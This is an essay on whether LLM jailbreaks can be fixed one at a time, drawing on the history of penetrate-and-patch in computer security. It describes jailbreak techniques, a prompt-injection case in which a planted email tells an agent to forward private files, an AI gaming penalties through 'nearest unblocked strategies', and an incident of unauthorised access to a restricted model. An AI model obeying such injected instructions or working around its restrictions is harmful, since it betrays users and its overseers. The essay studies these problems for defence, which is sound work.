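# The penetrate-and-patch critique of fixing language model jailbreaks one by one

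## Where the critique comes from in software security

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A user might put a forbidden request inside a story, or write it in a cipher that the model can read but that its refusal training didn't cover. Developers learn of many jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Developers usually respond with a patch, which may be further training on examples of the trick, a new rule in a filter that screens messages, or a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions that they place before every conversation). Attackers keep looking after a patch, and eventually someone finds another jailbreak.

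Security engineers use the term penetrate-and-patch for a cycle of attacking a finished system, repairing each hole found, repeating, and treating whatever survives as secure. The term is usually pejorative. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes early computer security work as a penetrate-and-patch task that in most cases never ended. Critics instead want systems that are secure by design, meaning that the builders have ruled out a whole class of attacks, including any that nobody has found yet. Their argument dates from the early 1970s, and some parts of it have much better evidence than others.

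### The Multics evaluation

At that time, the US Air Force could not trust any computer to keep users with different security clearances apart. It therefore dedicated each machine to the highest level of classified material on it and cleared every user to that level. A planning panel estimated the extra cost at perhaps $100 million a year. Multics, an operating system designed from the start with security as a primary goal, was one candidate for a shared machine. Honeywell, which sold Multics, thought it was already secure enough and at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve it. So two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to collect evidence by breaking into it. Their report came out in June 1974, and their *Thirty Years Later* (2002) reprinted it with a retrospective.

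Karger and Schell worked on the break-in less than half time and set out to find only one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, but they found more. The processor skipped its permission check when a program arranged certain instructions in one exact pattern, an error that engineers had apparently introduced while modifying the machine at MIT and then copied to every other site. Holes in the software let the two change their user identity, pass as an administrator, and remove their traces from the audit record afterwards. They conservatively estimated that the penetrations took 257 hours of labour and $1,560 of computer time. A recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics would have had the skill to carry them out.

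They also planted a trap door, hidden code that bypasses the normal checks when someone supplies a secret key. Honeywell unknowingly shipped a version of it to the Pentagon. That version was harmless, but changing one instruction would have activated it. Nobody noticed it until an audit at a General Motors site, about a year after the report hinted at its existence.

Karger and Schell's report summarises the findings of the planning panel whose study was published as *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). According to that summary, the insecurity of operating systems of the time was fundamental and "cannot be corrected by 'patches', 'fix-ups', or 'add-ons'". Having a "tiger team" of experts test the controls was not enough either, because such a team can show that holes exist but cannot show that none remain. Karger and Schell themselves concluded that fixes to any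 uncertified system bring no significant improvement in protection against deliberate attack.

They still thought the structure of Multics was sound enough to build a secure system on. In the meantime, they would have let users with Secret and Top Secret clearances share it after a serious review of the code for vulnerabilities, because they assumed that people with clearances would not attack it. They thought finding and fixing holes was acceptable where the users were trustworthy but failed against a determined enemy.

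### A small core that checks every access

The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a combination of hardware and software that stands between every program and all of the data. It has to meet three conditions:

- no one can tamper with it;
- every access to data goes through it, without exception;
- it is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

Commercial systems of the day tried to meet the first condition but failed. They generally violated the second by including bypasses for special software, the best known being an IBM service tool nicknamed SUPERZAP. They could not meet the third because they were too large and complex for anyone even to attempt a proof.

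Multics came closer because it applied one uniform check to every object in the system, whatever the request. Karger and Schell considered this its most outstanding feature. Older controls made security "a battle of wits" because they depended on a designer anticipating every kind of dangerous request.

Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, explained to Air Force readers how to build such a monitor, by then called a security kernel. The designers first specify exactly what the system must and must not do, using a mathematical model of who may see which information. They then prove that if the kernel follows the model, no program outside it can cause a breach, however that program behaves. An evaluator then only has to check that the kernel matches the model, instead of trying to imagine attacks, and a laboratory version of the kernel from 1974 had only about 1,000 instructions.

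That last check was less formal than the others, and Schell conceded that it relied more on careful engineering and extensive testing than on formal mathematics. He also mentioned, "in passing", that a tiger team had tried and failed to break the laboratory kernel, although he had ruled out that kind of evidence a few pages earlier in the same article. The Air Force never finished a full-sized version. It ordered an end to the programme in August 1976, with $8 million of work complete and roughly $10 million still to do. Other teams later showed that the idea was feasible by building kernels for commercial processors, but the major vendors largely ignored it.

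Schell's article also gives the fullest early account of why the "penetrate and patch treadmill" does not lead to security. New attackers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed, and a real enemy will bring new people. Most holes come from oversights in a hard design problem, not from stupidity, so whoever writes the fix is likely to make mistakes too. The designer also has to find every hole, while an attacker needs only one. Schell worried most about a future in which systems had improved enough that tiger teams found no holes, because people would then take this as proof of safety.

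In one of Schell's examples, Honeywell produced a new Multics computer that corrected the reported flaws, and the tiger team broke into that one too. Schell wrote that the new hole came from the corrections, but the 1974 report's account is more complicated. The old machine had imitated eight levels of privilege in software, with a separate access table for each. The new processor enforced the levels in hardware, so the programmers merged the tables. The merged table then held two entries for one highly privileged routine, one closed to ordinary users and the other open. The team found and exploited this in less than five hours. After a demonstration in September 1973, Honeywell took until March 1974 to identify the cause. The example shows how hard repair can be, but the hole came from a redesign and not a quick patch, which somewhat weakens the case for redesign as the cure.

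By 2002, Karger and Schell thought that security had got worse. Vendors were selling systems weaker than Multics for use on the open internet and relying on authorised hackers to vouch for them. Karger and Schell called this method "utterly useless" against malicious code with a secret trigger. They qualified the criticism in a footnote, which mentioned that one of them was by then working in an ethical hacking laboratory at IBM and accepted that penetration testing "can identify some vulnerabilities for repair". But a test that finds no vulnerabilities shows only that the particular team didn't find any.

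The retrospective also has the best concrete case of security by design in this literature. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a section of memory than that section can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Buffer overflows were among the most common ways of breaking into computers in 2002, but the published history of Multics contains essentially none. The programming language PL/I required programmers to declare a maximum length for every string of text, and compiled programs cut off anything longer. The hardware blocked data from being run as instructions, and the layout of memory meant that an overflow hit unused space. These protections did not depend on anyone discovering the attacks one at a time. Karger and Schell cautioned that overflows were still possible, though much less likely.

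### McGraw and the cost of late repair

The military argument reached commercial software in the 1990s, largely without the mathematics. McGraw (1998), in *Testing for security during development*, a three-page article whose subtitle calls for scrapping penetrate-and-patch, objected to the timing of security work. Companies brought in a tiger team after release, examined the network as a whole, and patched whatever specific holes the team had used. Since a large share of security failures start as mistakes in writing the software, McGraw wanted developers to analyse the code while they were still writing it, with techniques that had already worked for safety-critical systems. (McGraw later turned to AI, and has worked at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning since 2019, according to McGraw's 2026 curriculum vitae.)

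Four years later, McGraw (2002) repeated the objection in *Building Secure Software*, one side of a debate in the magazine *IEEE Software*, arguing that filters and patches treat symptoms after attackers have exploited them and leave the cause, badly designed software, in place. McGraw added a business argument, citing figures from the engineering company TRW. Fixing a defect cost over $10,000 during testing or maintenance, but under $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. These figures are weak evidence because they concern software defects in general rather than security holes, McGraw reports them second-hand, and they cover only the cost of fixing a mistake already found. They leave out the cost of finding it early, which may be most of the difficulty when the kind of attack is unknown.

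McGraw's opponent in the debate, Greg Hoglund, accepted most of the diagnosis but still defended the "band-aid". He argued that careful coding will never produce software without bugs and does nothing about the virus that someone releases tomorrow. He admitted that a filter for known attacks won't stop a skilled lone attacker, but said it does stop the many people who download that attacker's tool, and gives the developers more time. McGraw conceded that people who only use software, and cannot influence how anyone builds it, should protect it as best they can.

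McGraw asked for less than Schell did. Schell's kernel was supposed to come with a proof of security, so that evaluating it would not depend on outwitting attackers. McGraw and John Viega wrote in *Introduction to Software Security*, a chapter of their book, that nobody can ever prove a moderately complex system secure, and that security is a matter of managing risk against cost and deadlines. McGraw wanted developers to adopt better habits and look for flaws earlier. People who invoke "the critique of penetrate-and-patch" often conflate these two positions.

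By 2005 McGraw was even recommending penetration tests, in moderation. *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (McGraw, 2005) describes the typical test as one that finds a hole or two at the end of development, when little time or money remains for repairs, and leaves everybody feeling good. A better test starts from an analysis of where the system is most at risk. It also probes all the defences together in the place where they run, which no laboratory exercise can do.

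### Ranum's two charges and a reply

The most famous attack on penetrate-and-patch is *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a 2005 essay by the firewall designer Marcus Ranum. Ranum had already mocked the practice as "find a bug, fix a bug" in a 2000 column, *The Network Police Blotter*, but welcomed software that would install its own patches, since users so often failed to. Schneier (2005) shared the essay on a widely read security blog and called Ranum thought-provoking, without promising to agree. Two of the six ideas, which Ranum treated separately, are relevant here.

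"Enumerating badness" means listing everything known to be harmful and blocking it. Ranum argued that it would be far easier to list the legitimate programs on a computer and refuse everything else. An antivirus program of the time had to recognise more than 75,000 viruses, with hundreds of new threats arriving each month, while Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. Ranum had used a similar approach for a banking website, diverting all traffic that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and reported that the site had held up well.

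The term "penetrate and patch" criticizes repairing the system itself one hole at a time. Ranum described the practice as a short computer program that finds a hole, fixes it and repeats, with steps for self-congratulation and getting hacked anyway. The result is software "toughened by trial and error" but no better designed. Ranum argued that if the method worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. The mail programs Postfix and Qmail, which were divided into compartments with limited privileges, had very few. The comparison gives his argument some support, but two well-chosen mail programs are a small sample, and a web browser does much more.

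The security firm Errata Security answered Ranum in *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential* (2008). Part of the reply is that competent testers recommend more than a fix for the hole they found. If they guess a password, they recommend a stricter password policy and regular checks as well as a new password. If they get in through a buffer overflow, they recommend memory that cannot execute data and a randomised memory layout, which hamper overflows nobody has found yet. This is a good answer to Ranum's caricature but also a large concession, because the value now lies in the design change, and Multics already had non-executable data in the early 1970s.

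Errata Security pointed out that developers keep adding code to Internet Explorer, and new code brings new holes. The firm claimed that if the industry had frozen Windows 98 and audited it for ten years, no vulnerabilities would remain. Nobody has tested that claim, and Schell's experience of new teams finding new holes counts against it. But the point about new code does undermine Ranum's inference, because a steady flow of bugs in a changing product cannot show that the old repairs failed. The point also gives no reason to expect that patching will ever be finished.

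Errata Security's reply is strongest where it argues that programmers learn from seeing attacks. The firm imagined Ranum selling unicycles and telling a beginner who keeps falling off to do it right the first time, though the beginner does not know what right is. It reported that many programmers still did not believe that attackers could exploit certain overflows until someone showed them. McGraw agreed on this point, saying in a LinuxSecurity interview about a book on breaking software that the only reasonable way to harden a program is to understand attacks deeply.

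Three claims from this dispute recur in the argument over jailbreaks. The first is that testing cannot prove the absence of holes. This is nearly a logical truth for any system with more possible inputs than anyone can try, though it doesn't settle how much confidence a long run of failed attacks should give. The second is that patches treat symptoms, which is true of a repair that blocks one attack and leaves the design unchanged, but less true of the repairs that Errata Security had in mind. The third is that late repair costs more than early repair. This claim has the least evidence, and it assumes that the builders could have known at the start what a correct design would look like.

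## The argument applied to language models

Critics of jailbreak patching have rebuilt most of the security engineers' argument, usually a piece at a time and often without the old name for it. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible inputs is too large for anyone to search.
2. A patch answers the example that someone found, not its cause.
3. A patch can damage other behaviour.
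4. Attackers adapt to each patch.
5. Therefore a record of closed jailbreaks is poor evidence about the ones that remain.

### Too many inputs to search

The phrase "penetrate and patch" appears in the *Hackers' Almanack*, which the hacker conference DEF CON released with the University of Chicago in early February 2025, as Axios reported in *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). In its summary, DEF CON tells AI developers to move beyond penetrate and patch and build systems that are "secure by design". The chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit".

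Most of that chapter's argument comes from Sven Cattell, who ran public red-teaming exercises at the conference in 2023 and 2024. Cattell writes that nobody can guarantee a model's safety by covering all its possible inputs, and that even the largest companies cannot afford test sets for every use and restriction. Cattell proposes organising the work of finding and fixing flaws better rather than abandoning it, with clear statements of what each model is for and a standing programme through which outsiders report flaws. The 2024 exercise was a small trial of this, in which nearly 500 people took part and 48 of them shared $7,850 in rewards. Cattell's goal for AI security is to make any break "expensive and short lived", not impossible. Patching can serve that goal, so the title is much harsher than Cattell's actual position.

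The arithmetic supports Cattell. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of a thousand tokens, too many to test. Nobody can test a processor on every pair of 64-bit numbers either, but engineers trust its addition because one argument about the circuit covers all the pairs. The number of possible prompts matters only because developers have no comparable argument about what a model will refuse.

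In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, warned alignment researchers about how a similar search had gone for image classifiers. The talk starts with a photograph that a classifier labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After an attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Attackers find such alterations by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model. They calculate which small change to the image would most increase the model's error, make the change, and repeat.

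Researchers can search for an image classifier's flaws automatically, which they can't do for ordinary software. Yet they made very limited progress in ten years and over 9,000 papers, and the best defences had hardly improved since 2020. Carlini took one defence from a leading security conference and changed a single character in the code that attacked it, so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction. The classifier's accuracy was 92% on unaltered images and 5% under the changed attack.

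Carlini expected the problem to be worse for language models in one respect, because no one can write down a mathematical function that detects every set of bomb-making instructions, and so no one can tell reliably whether a defence works. Carlini also accepted that a good defence might be easier to build for text, which has far fewer dimensions than an image. The image defences also faced a very severe test, in which the attacker can see the entire model and alter any pixel at will, while someone trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot usually sees only its replies.

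### Repairing the example or the cause

*Security Mindset* (2022), by the pseudonymous security tester elspood, describes a client who kept blocking individual attacks without fixing the flaw that allowed them. The client's website was open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types code into a form and the site later runs it in other visitors' browsers. The proper fix is to encode whatever the site displays so that browsers treat it as plain text. The client instead wrote a filter for the particular attack in elspood's report. Every year after that, elspood got past the filter and reported the same hole, and the client wrote a more complicated filter. elspood calls this "whac-a-mole" and, more generally, blacklisting.

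elspood nevertheless advises people to keep making blacklists. The software industry needed a great many examples of cross-site scripting before anyone understood what the right fix looked like, and the next example might be the one that makes it clear. elspood was writing about the alignment of future AI systems, and worried that researchers there would not get many real examples to learn from. Jailbreaks are plentiful, so the concession applies to them more strongly than to elspood's own subject. What the story can't show is that jailbreaks have a single cause waiting for someone to find it, as cross-site scripting did.

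Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, gave a theoretical reason to expect each patch to be followed by a similar problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to start, describes an AI that picks whichever action scores highest on some measure. Its programmers dislike that action, so they penalise it and everything they think resembles it. The AI then picks the highest-scoring action left, which is likely to be a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it sets out to invent a new one, and when they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so.

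This happens only if the AI searches for actions by their results, the world contains too many similar actions for anyone to list, and the programmers cannot define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square would work because anyone can check all the other squares. Yudkowsky's remedy is similar to Ranum's. He would permit a list of approved actions instead of forbidding a list of bad ones.

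Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the article that an AI built to maximise a goal minus some improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and doubted that sensible people would build one. That reply doesn't help with jailbreaks, because there a person searches for a way around the patches. An attacker can try endless similar wordings and doesn't care which one works, and developers can't define a harmful answer exactly. Yudkowsky's argument may therefore fit jailbreaks better than the systems he had in mind.

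The blog post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests a possible alternative to patching failures one by one. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner has to keep adding rules. The post suggests giving the robot the whole list of rules and having it learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. A commenter gave a less hopeful example from the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The organisers changed the rules to stop one of its tricks. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

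Developers who train a model on examples of a jailbreak are counting on the fix to cover similar attacks too, since training always generalises to some extent, whereas a filter that looks for exact words does not. Fixes to ordinary software differ in the same way. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Secure Systems Development* (2020), Microsoft learned that fixing one hole in Windows was not enough, because whoever wrote the faulty code might have made the same mistake in a dozen other places. Its engineers began updating their tools to find and remove all the similar bugs. The claim that patches miss the cause is therefore true of some patches but not others, and developers should measure how widely each fix applies.

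### Damage to other behaviour

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fixing a jailbreak makes something else worse. It studied activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs to push it towards refusing. The researchers ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections on eight open models and kept 50 failures per model, all cases in which the model gave usable harmful help.

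They then applied four steering methods to four of the models and tried 30 prompts around every failure. Twenty were harmful: the original and 19 rewordings of it, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten were harmless, and either copied the structure of the original or reused its alarming words. A precise repair would make the model refuse the twenty and answer the ten. The researchers also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers commonly use to check for side effects. Four of the sixteen combinations show the range of results:

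| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 points |
| AdaSteer on Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.85 points |
| CAST on Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| AST on Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |

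A developer who checked only MMLU would have judged CAST harmless on Llama 8B, though it made the model refuse about a quarter of innocent requests similar to those behind the failure. AdaSteer on Mistral 7B did little damage on these requests but caused a large loss of general knowledge. All sixteen combinations of method and model lowered both MMLU and the score on these requests to some degree, although AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B came fairly close to repairing only the failure.

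This is good evidence that patches can do damage, but the four models are small and steering is only one way to patch. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens messages, doesn't affect the main model's knowledge, though it can still block innocent requests. The results are also some evidence against the claim that a patch fixes only the example that was found, because refusals of the harmful prompts rose in every case, and nearly all of those prompts were rewordings. But a misspelled version of an old prompt is a much easier test than a new kind of jailbreak.

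Patches to ordinary software can also cause new problems. Anderson recalls in his textbook chapter that IBM engineers used to estimate that 15% of bug fixes introduced a new bug or brought back an old one. That was before automated regression tests, which rerun a large set of old checks after every change. The risk of such damage is therefore a stronger reason to test patches properly than to give up patching.

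### Attackers who respond

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, and of distrusting it until there is reason to think it cannot be. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky urged AI researchers to adopt it. Unlike a bridge builder, who has to find a design that stands up, the designer of a secure system has to find one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of after studying it. The failure of all attacks so far is only a probabilistic argument that the next one will fail. Yudkowsky added in the comments that fixing the known holes does not justify certainty that a system is unbreakable.

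Gary McGraw has applied the point to language models most bluntly. In McGraw and Farrow (2024), *Interview with Gary McGraw*, he compares red-teaming a model to penetration testing and says, "You cannot pen test your way to security." He is rejecting the idea that a new system can be declared secure if none of the known attacks works on it. He attributes this idea to NIST, the US standards agency, without citing anything NIST has written. His objection is still sound, because an attacker who is blocked by a patch has good reason to try an attack that wasn't tested.

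In May 2026, McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published *No Security Meter for AI*, which compares AI security today with software security in 1998, the year of McGraw's article against penetrate-and-patch. In 1998 the software industry was preoccupied with buffer overflows and penetration tests. The institute says most security people in 2026 are still talking about red-teaming and prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. It mainly objects to benchmarks, which it thinks cannot measure security at all. It cites research from Berkeley showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents would give near-perfect scores to a system that had completed no tasks.

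The institute wants AI to follow the route that software took, from penetration tests to analysis of code and design, and then to standards for how companies do security work. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, recommended the report and reprinted its summary. But the history of software after 1998 only partially supports the critics. Anderson writes in his textbook chapter that engineers once hoped to escape penetrate-and-patch through formal methods and designs that gave attackers fewer targets, but that this "didn't really work" outside a few special cases such as cryptographic equipment. By the early 2000s the industry had decided to manage its patching better. If AI security is now where software security was in 1998, it may be heading for better-managed patching rather than an end to patching.

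### Counting the holes

How little a record of repairs proves depends on how many bugs a program has and how quickly testing finds them. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example in which a large program has a million bugs, and a tester finds any particular one once per billion hours on average. An attacker named Paddy can spend 1,000 hours a year testing. A defender named Brian has the source code, control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and 10 million hours of testing a year.

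With a million bugs to find, testing uncovers one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in the first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding Paddy's, but those results would require 100 million hours of testing. The error overstates the defender's chances. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug within ten years, but on the stated assumptions the chance by then is only about 10%. If Paddy starts looking after Brian's first year of repairs, those 10 million hours have added roughly ten hours to Paddy's search.

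After T hours of testing, a hole that turns up on average once per billion hours is still open with probability e^(−T/1,000,000,000). The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. The cases that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real program or model.

If each repair also closed 99 related holes, the million holes would fall into 10,000 families of 100, and Brian could close a whole family by finding any member of it. After 10 million hours, the chance that he had closed Paddy's hole would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. It would be below 100% because many of his finds would be in families he had already closed. More than a third of the holes would remain, and Paddy could find one in about 2,700 hours. With families of 1,000, there would be about a 96% chance that no holes remained, so making each repair generalise ten times further would turn a modest nuisance for the attacker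 into a nearly complete defence.

Suppose instead that the program had only ten holes, all unrelated. An attacker would need about 100 million hours to find one, which at Paddy's pace is 100,000 years. Brian's repairs would add almost nothing to the program's safety, since in a typical year he would find no holes either. The program would be safe because holes were scarce, and a long run of failed attacks would be evidence of that. A long list of closed jailbreaks suggests that a model's holes are not this scarce.

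Anderson recognized that defenders might escape the problem if a new compiler removed every bug of one common type at once, or if designers made the security-critical part of a system small enough for them to find all its bugs. He also considered that only 1% of bugs might matter for security, but thought this changed little because the attacker, Paddy, could recruit a hundred helpers.

The model gives defenders poor odds because every bug in it is equally hard to find. When Anderson restated the example in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he called it an extreme case. Elsewhere in that paper, some bugs are easier to find than others, testers remove the easy ones first, and the chance of failure falls roughly as K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time then halves the failure rate, so repairs lengthen an attacker's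 search in proportion to the testing done. Jailbreaks probably also vary in how hard they are to find, since some tricks occur to almost everybody. But Anderson noted that a second tester can quickly find several bugs in a program that looked very reliable to the first, because people differ in what they think to try.

### Whether the comparison with security holds

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks intuitions from computer security are a bad guide to alignment, by which Pope means training AI systems to have good values. Security engineers face an intelligent opponent who looks for flaws, whereas mathematical principles, not an opponent, determine what a training process produces. Pope also thinks researchers have made enormous progress in getting models to follow the intention behind their training, mostly because large pretrained models can work out a general rule from limited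 examples.

Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once built. One critic answered that this is why developers need the security mindset earlier, when they choose what to train for. Christiano had raised a related doubt in a comment on Arbital's article. He thought the article likened unintended goals that arise in training to an intelligent attacker without defending the claim.

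This dispute matters much less for jailbreaks, where the opponent is a person who reads about the latest patch and tries to get round it. But Pope's point about general rules still applies. If a model can work out from a few examples what a patch is meant to prevent, each patch closes many related holes, and a defender like Brian has a much better chance.

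## What secure design could mean for a language model

Schell's alternative to penetrate-and-patch for operating systems was a small kernel that checked every access to data. A language model has no obvious place for such a kernel, because the same network stores all the model's knowledge and generates all its answers. Recent proposals mostly assume that jailbreaks will continue to succeed and focus on reducing the harm they cause. Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, limit what a jailbroken model can do, or restrict who can use it.

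### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A jailbreak cannot extract a fact that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this protection goes for biology relevant to weapons. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier read the flagged documents intended for the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training needed. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

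On WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scores each answer separately, so a model cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

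They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. This is a harsher test than a jailbreak because the attacker has to possess the model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models largely resisted the attack. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, quickly failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

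Filtering training data comes close to security by design, but only for knowledge the model must recall from training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the dangerous text can already read it, which is reassuring for a small model but less so for one that understands the text much better than its user does.

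Deciding what to remove is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was a target, and it removed over 8% of the training data. The paper favours confining knowledge of a subject to particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It concedes that filtering is poorly suited to knowledge with both good and bad uses, where developers care more about what users can get out of a model than about the knowledge it contains. It still considers filtering safer, because safeguards added after training are weak.

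*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps dangerous knowledge in the model and trains the model to use it only when a special marker precedes its answer. The provider's software can write the marker there, but a user can't, and the model refuses anyone who pastes it into a prompt. This suits legitimate users better than erasing the knowledge, but it also leaves the knowledge where a jailbreak might reach it, as the paper acknowledges.

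Filtering training data works best for removing facts that appear in identifiable documents. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on the ability to read code, which a developer can hardly remove from a model that people use for programming.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

An AI agent that reads a user's email may come across a message with a hidden instruction to forward private files. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the user's request and the attacker's message reach the model as the same kind of text. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, separates the two. It builds on the "dual LLM pattern", which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023.

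*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program that sets which actions the agent will take and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It can supply a value that the program needs, such as a date from an email, but cannot change the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy before carrying it out, much as a reference monitor checks every access.

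The checks matter because an ordinary restriction on tools is too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker could use that permission to send out secrets in a plausible message. A rule based on where data came from could block that message and still allow the user's own emails.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three common defences on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack, with comparatively little loss of usefulness. One of those defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text and relies on the model following that request. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the quarantined model resisting the attack. The paper also extends the design to teams of agents, where an instruction hidden in a database could otherwise pass from the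 agent that reads the database to the one that directs the work.

Someone still has to write the policies, and a deceived reader can still return a false date or a misleading summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python makes it hard to guarantee where information flows, and recommends a simpler language built for security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans without running them.

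All of this addresses prompt injection much more than jailbreaks. CaMeL protects a user from third parties, so it treats the user's request as trusted. If the user asks for forbidden text, the separation does not stop the model from writing it. It could at most block some harmful actions that the user asks an agent to take.

### Restricting who may use the model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Restricting access this way means fewer people can look for a jailbreak, and the developer knows who they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining restricted access with filtering. A provider could train a model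 without dangerous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a database that holds the missing material.

The evidence on restricted access comes from incidents rather than experiments, and some of it is discouraging. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April 2026. The White House also said that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that this case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing a threat from the government.

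Restricting access to a model also keeps out honest people. Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and designed early programmes that pay outsiders for reporting software flaws, wants defenders to have broad access as soon as possible. Moussouris argues that flaws remain in software whether or not a model is allowed to find them, and that adversaries will keep looking. Developers also cannot restrict a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download.

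### The missing specification

Schell could ask for a proof because a security kernel had an exact specification. A rule like "Do not help with harm" is too vague to check a model against. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. One is always forbidden, such as writing ransomware, and Anthropic intends to allow another, such as debugging. The other two are high-risk and low-risk "dual use" requests, which are useful to both attackers and defenders. A professional hired to break into a company's network may need the same help as a criminal. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a model usually has only the user's word for either.

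The boundary also moves as other tools improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but is willing to let it find those that they can. An answer can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity works the same way, and uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would count as serious, while one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so nobody could verify that a model follows such a rule by examining the model alone.

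Proofs about ordinary software are meanwhile becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in proving properties of code. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it matters little if a model makes things up in this kind of work, because a small, verified program checks every proof and rejects invalid ones.

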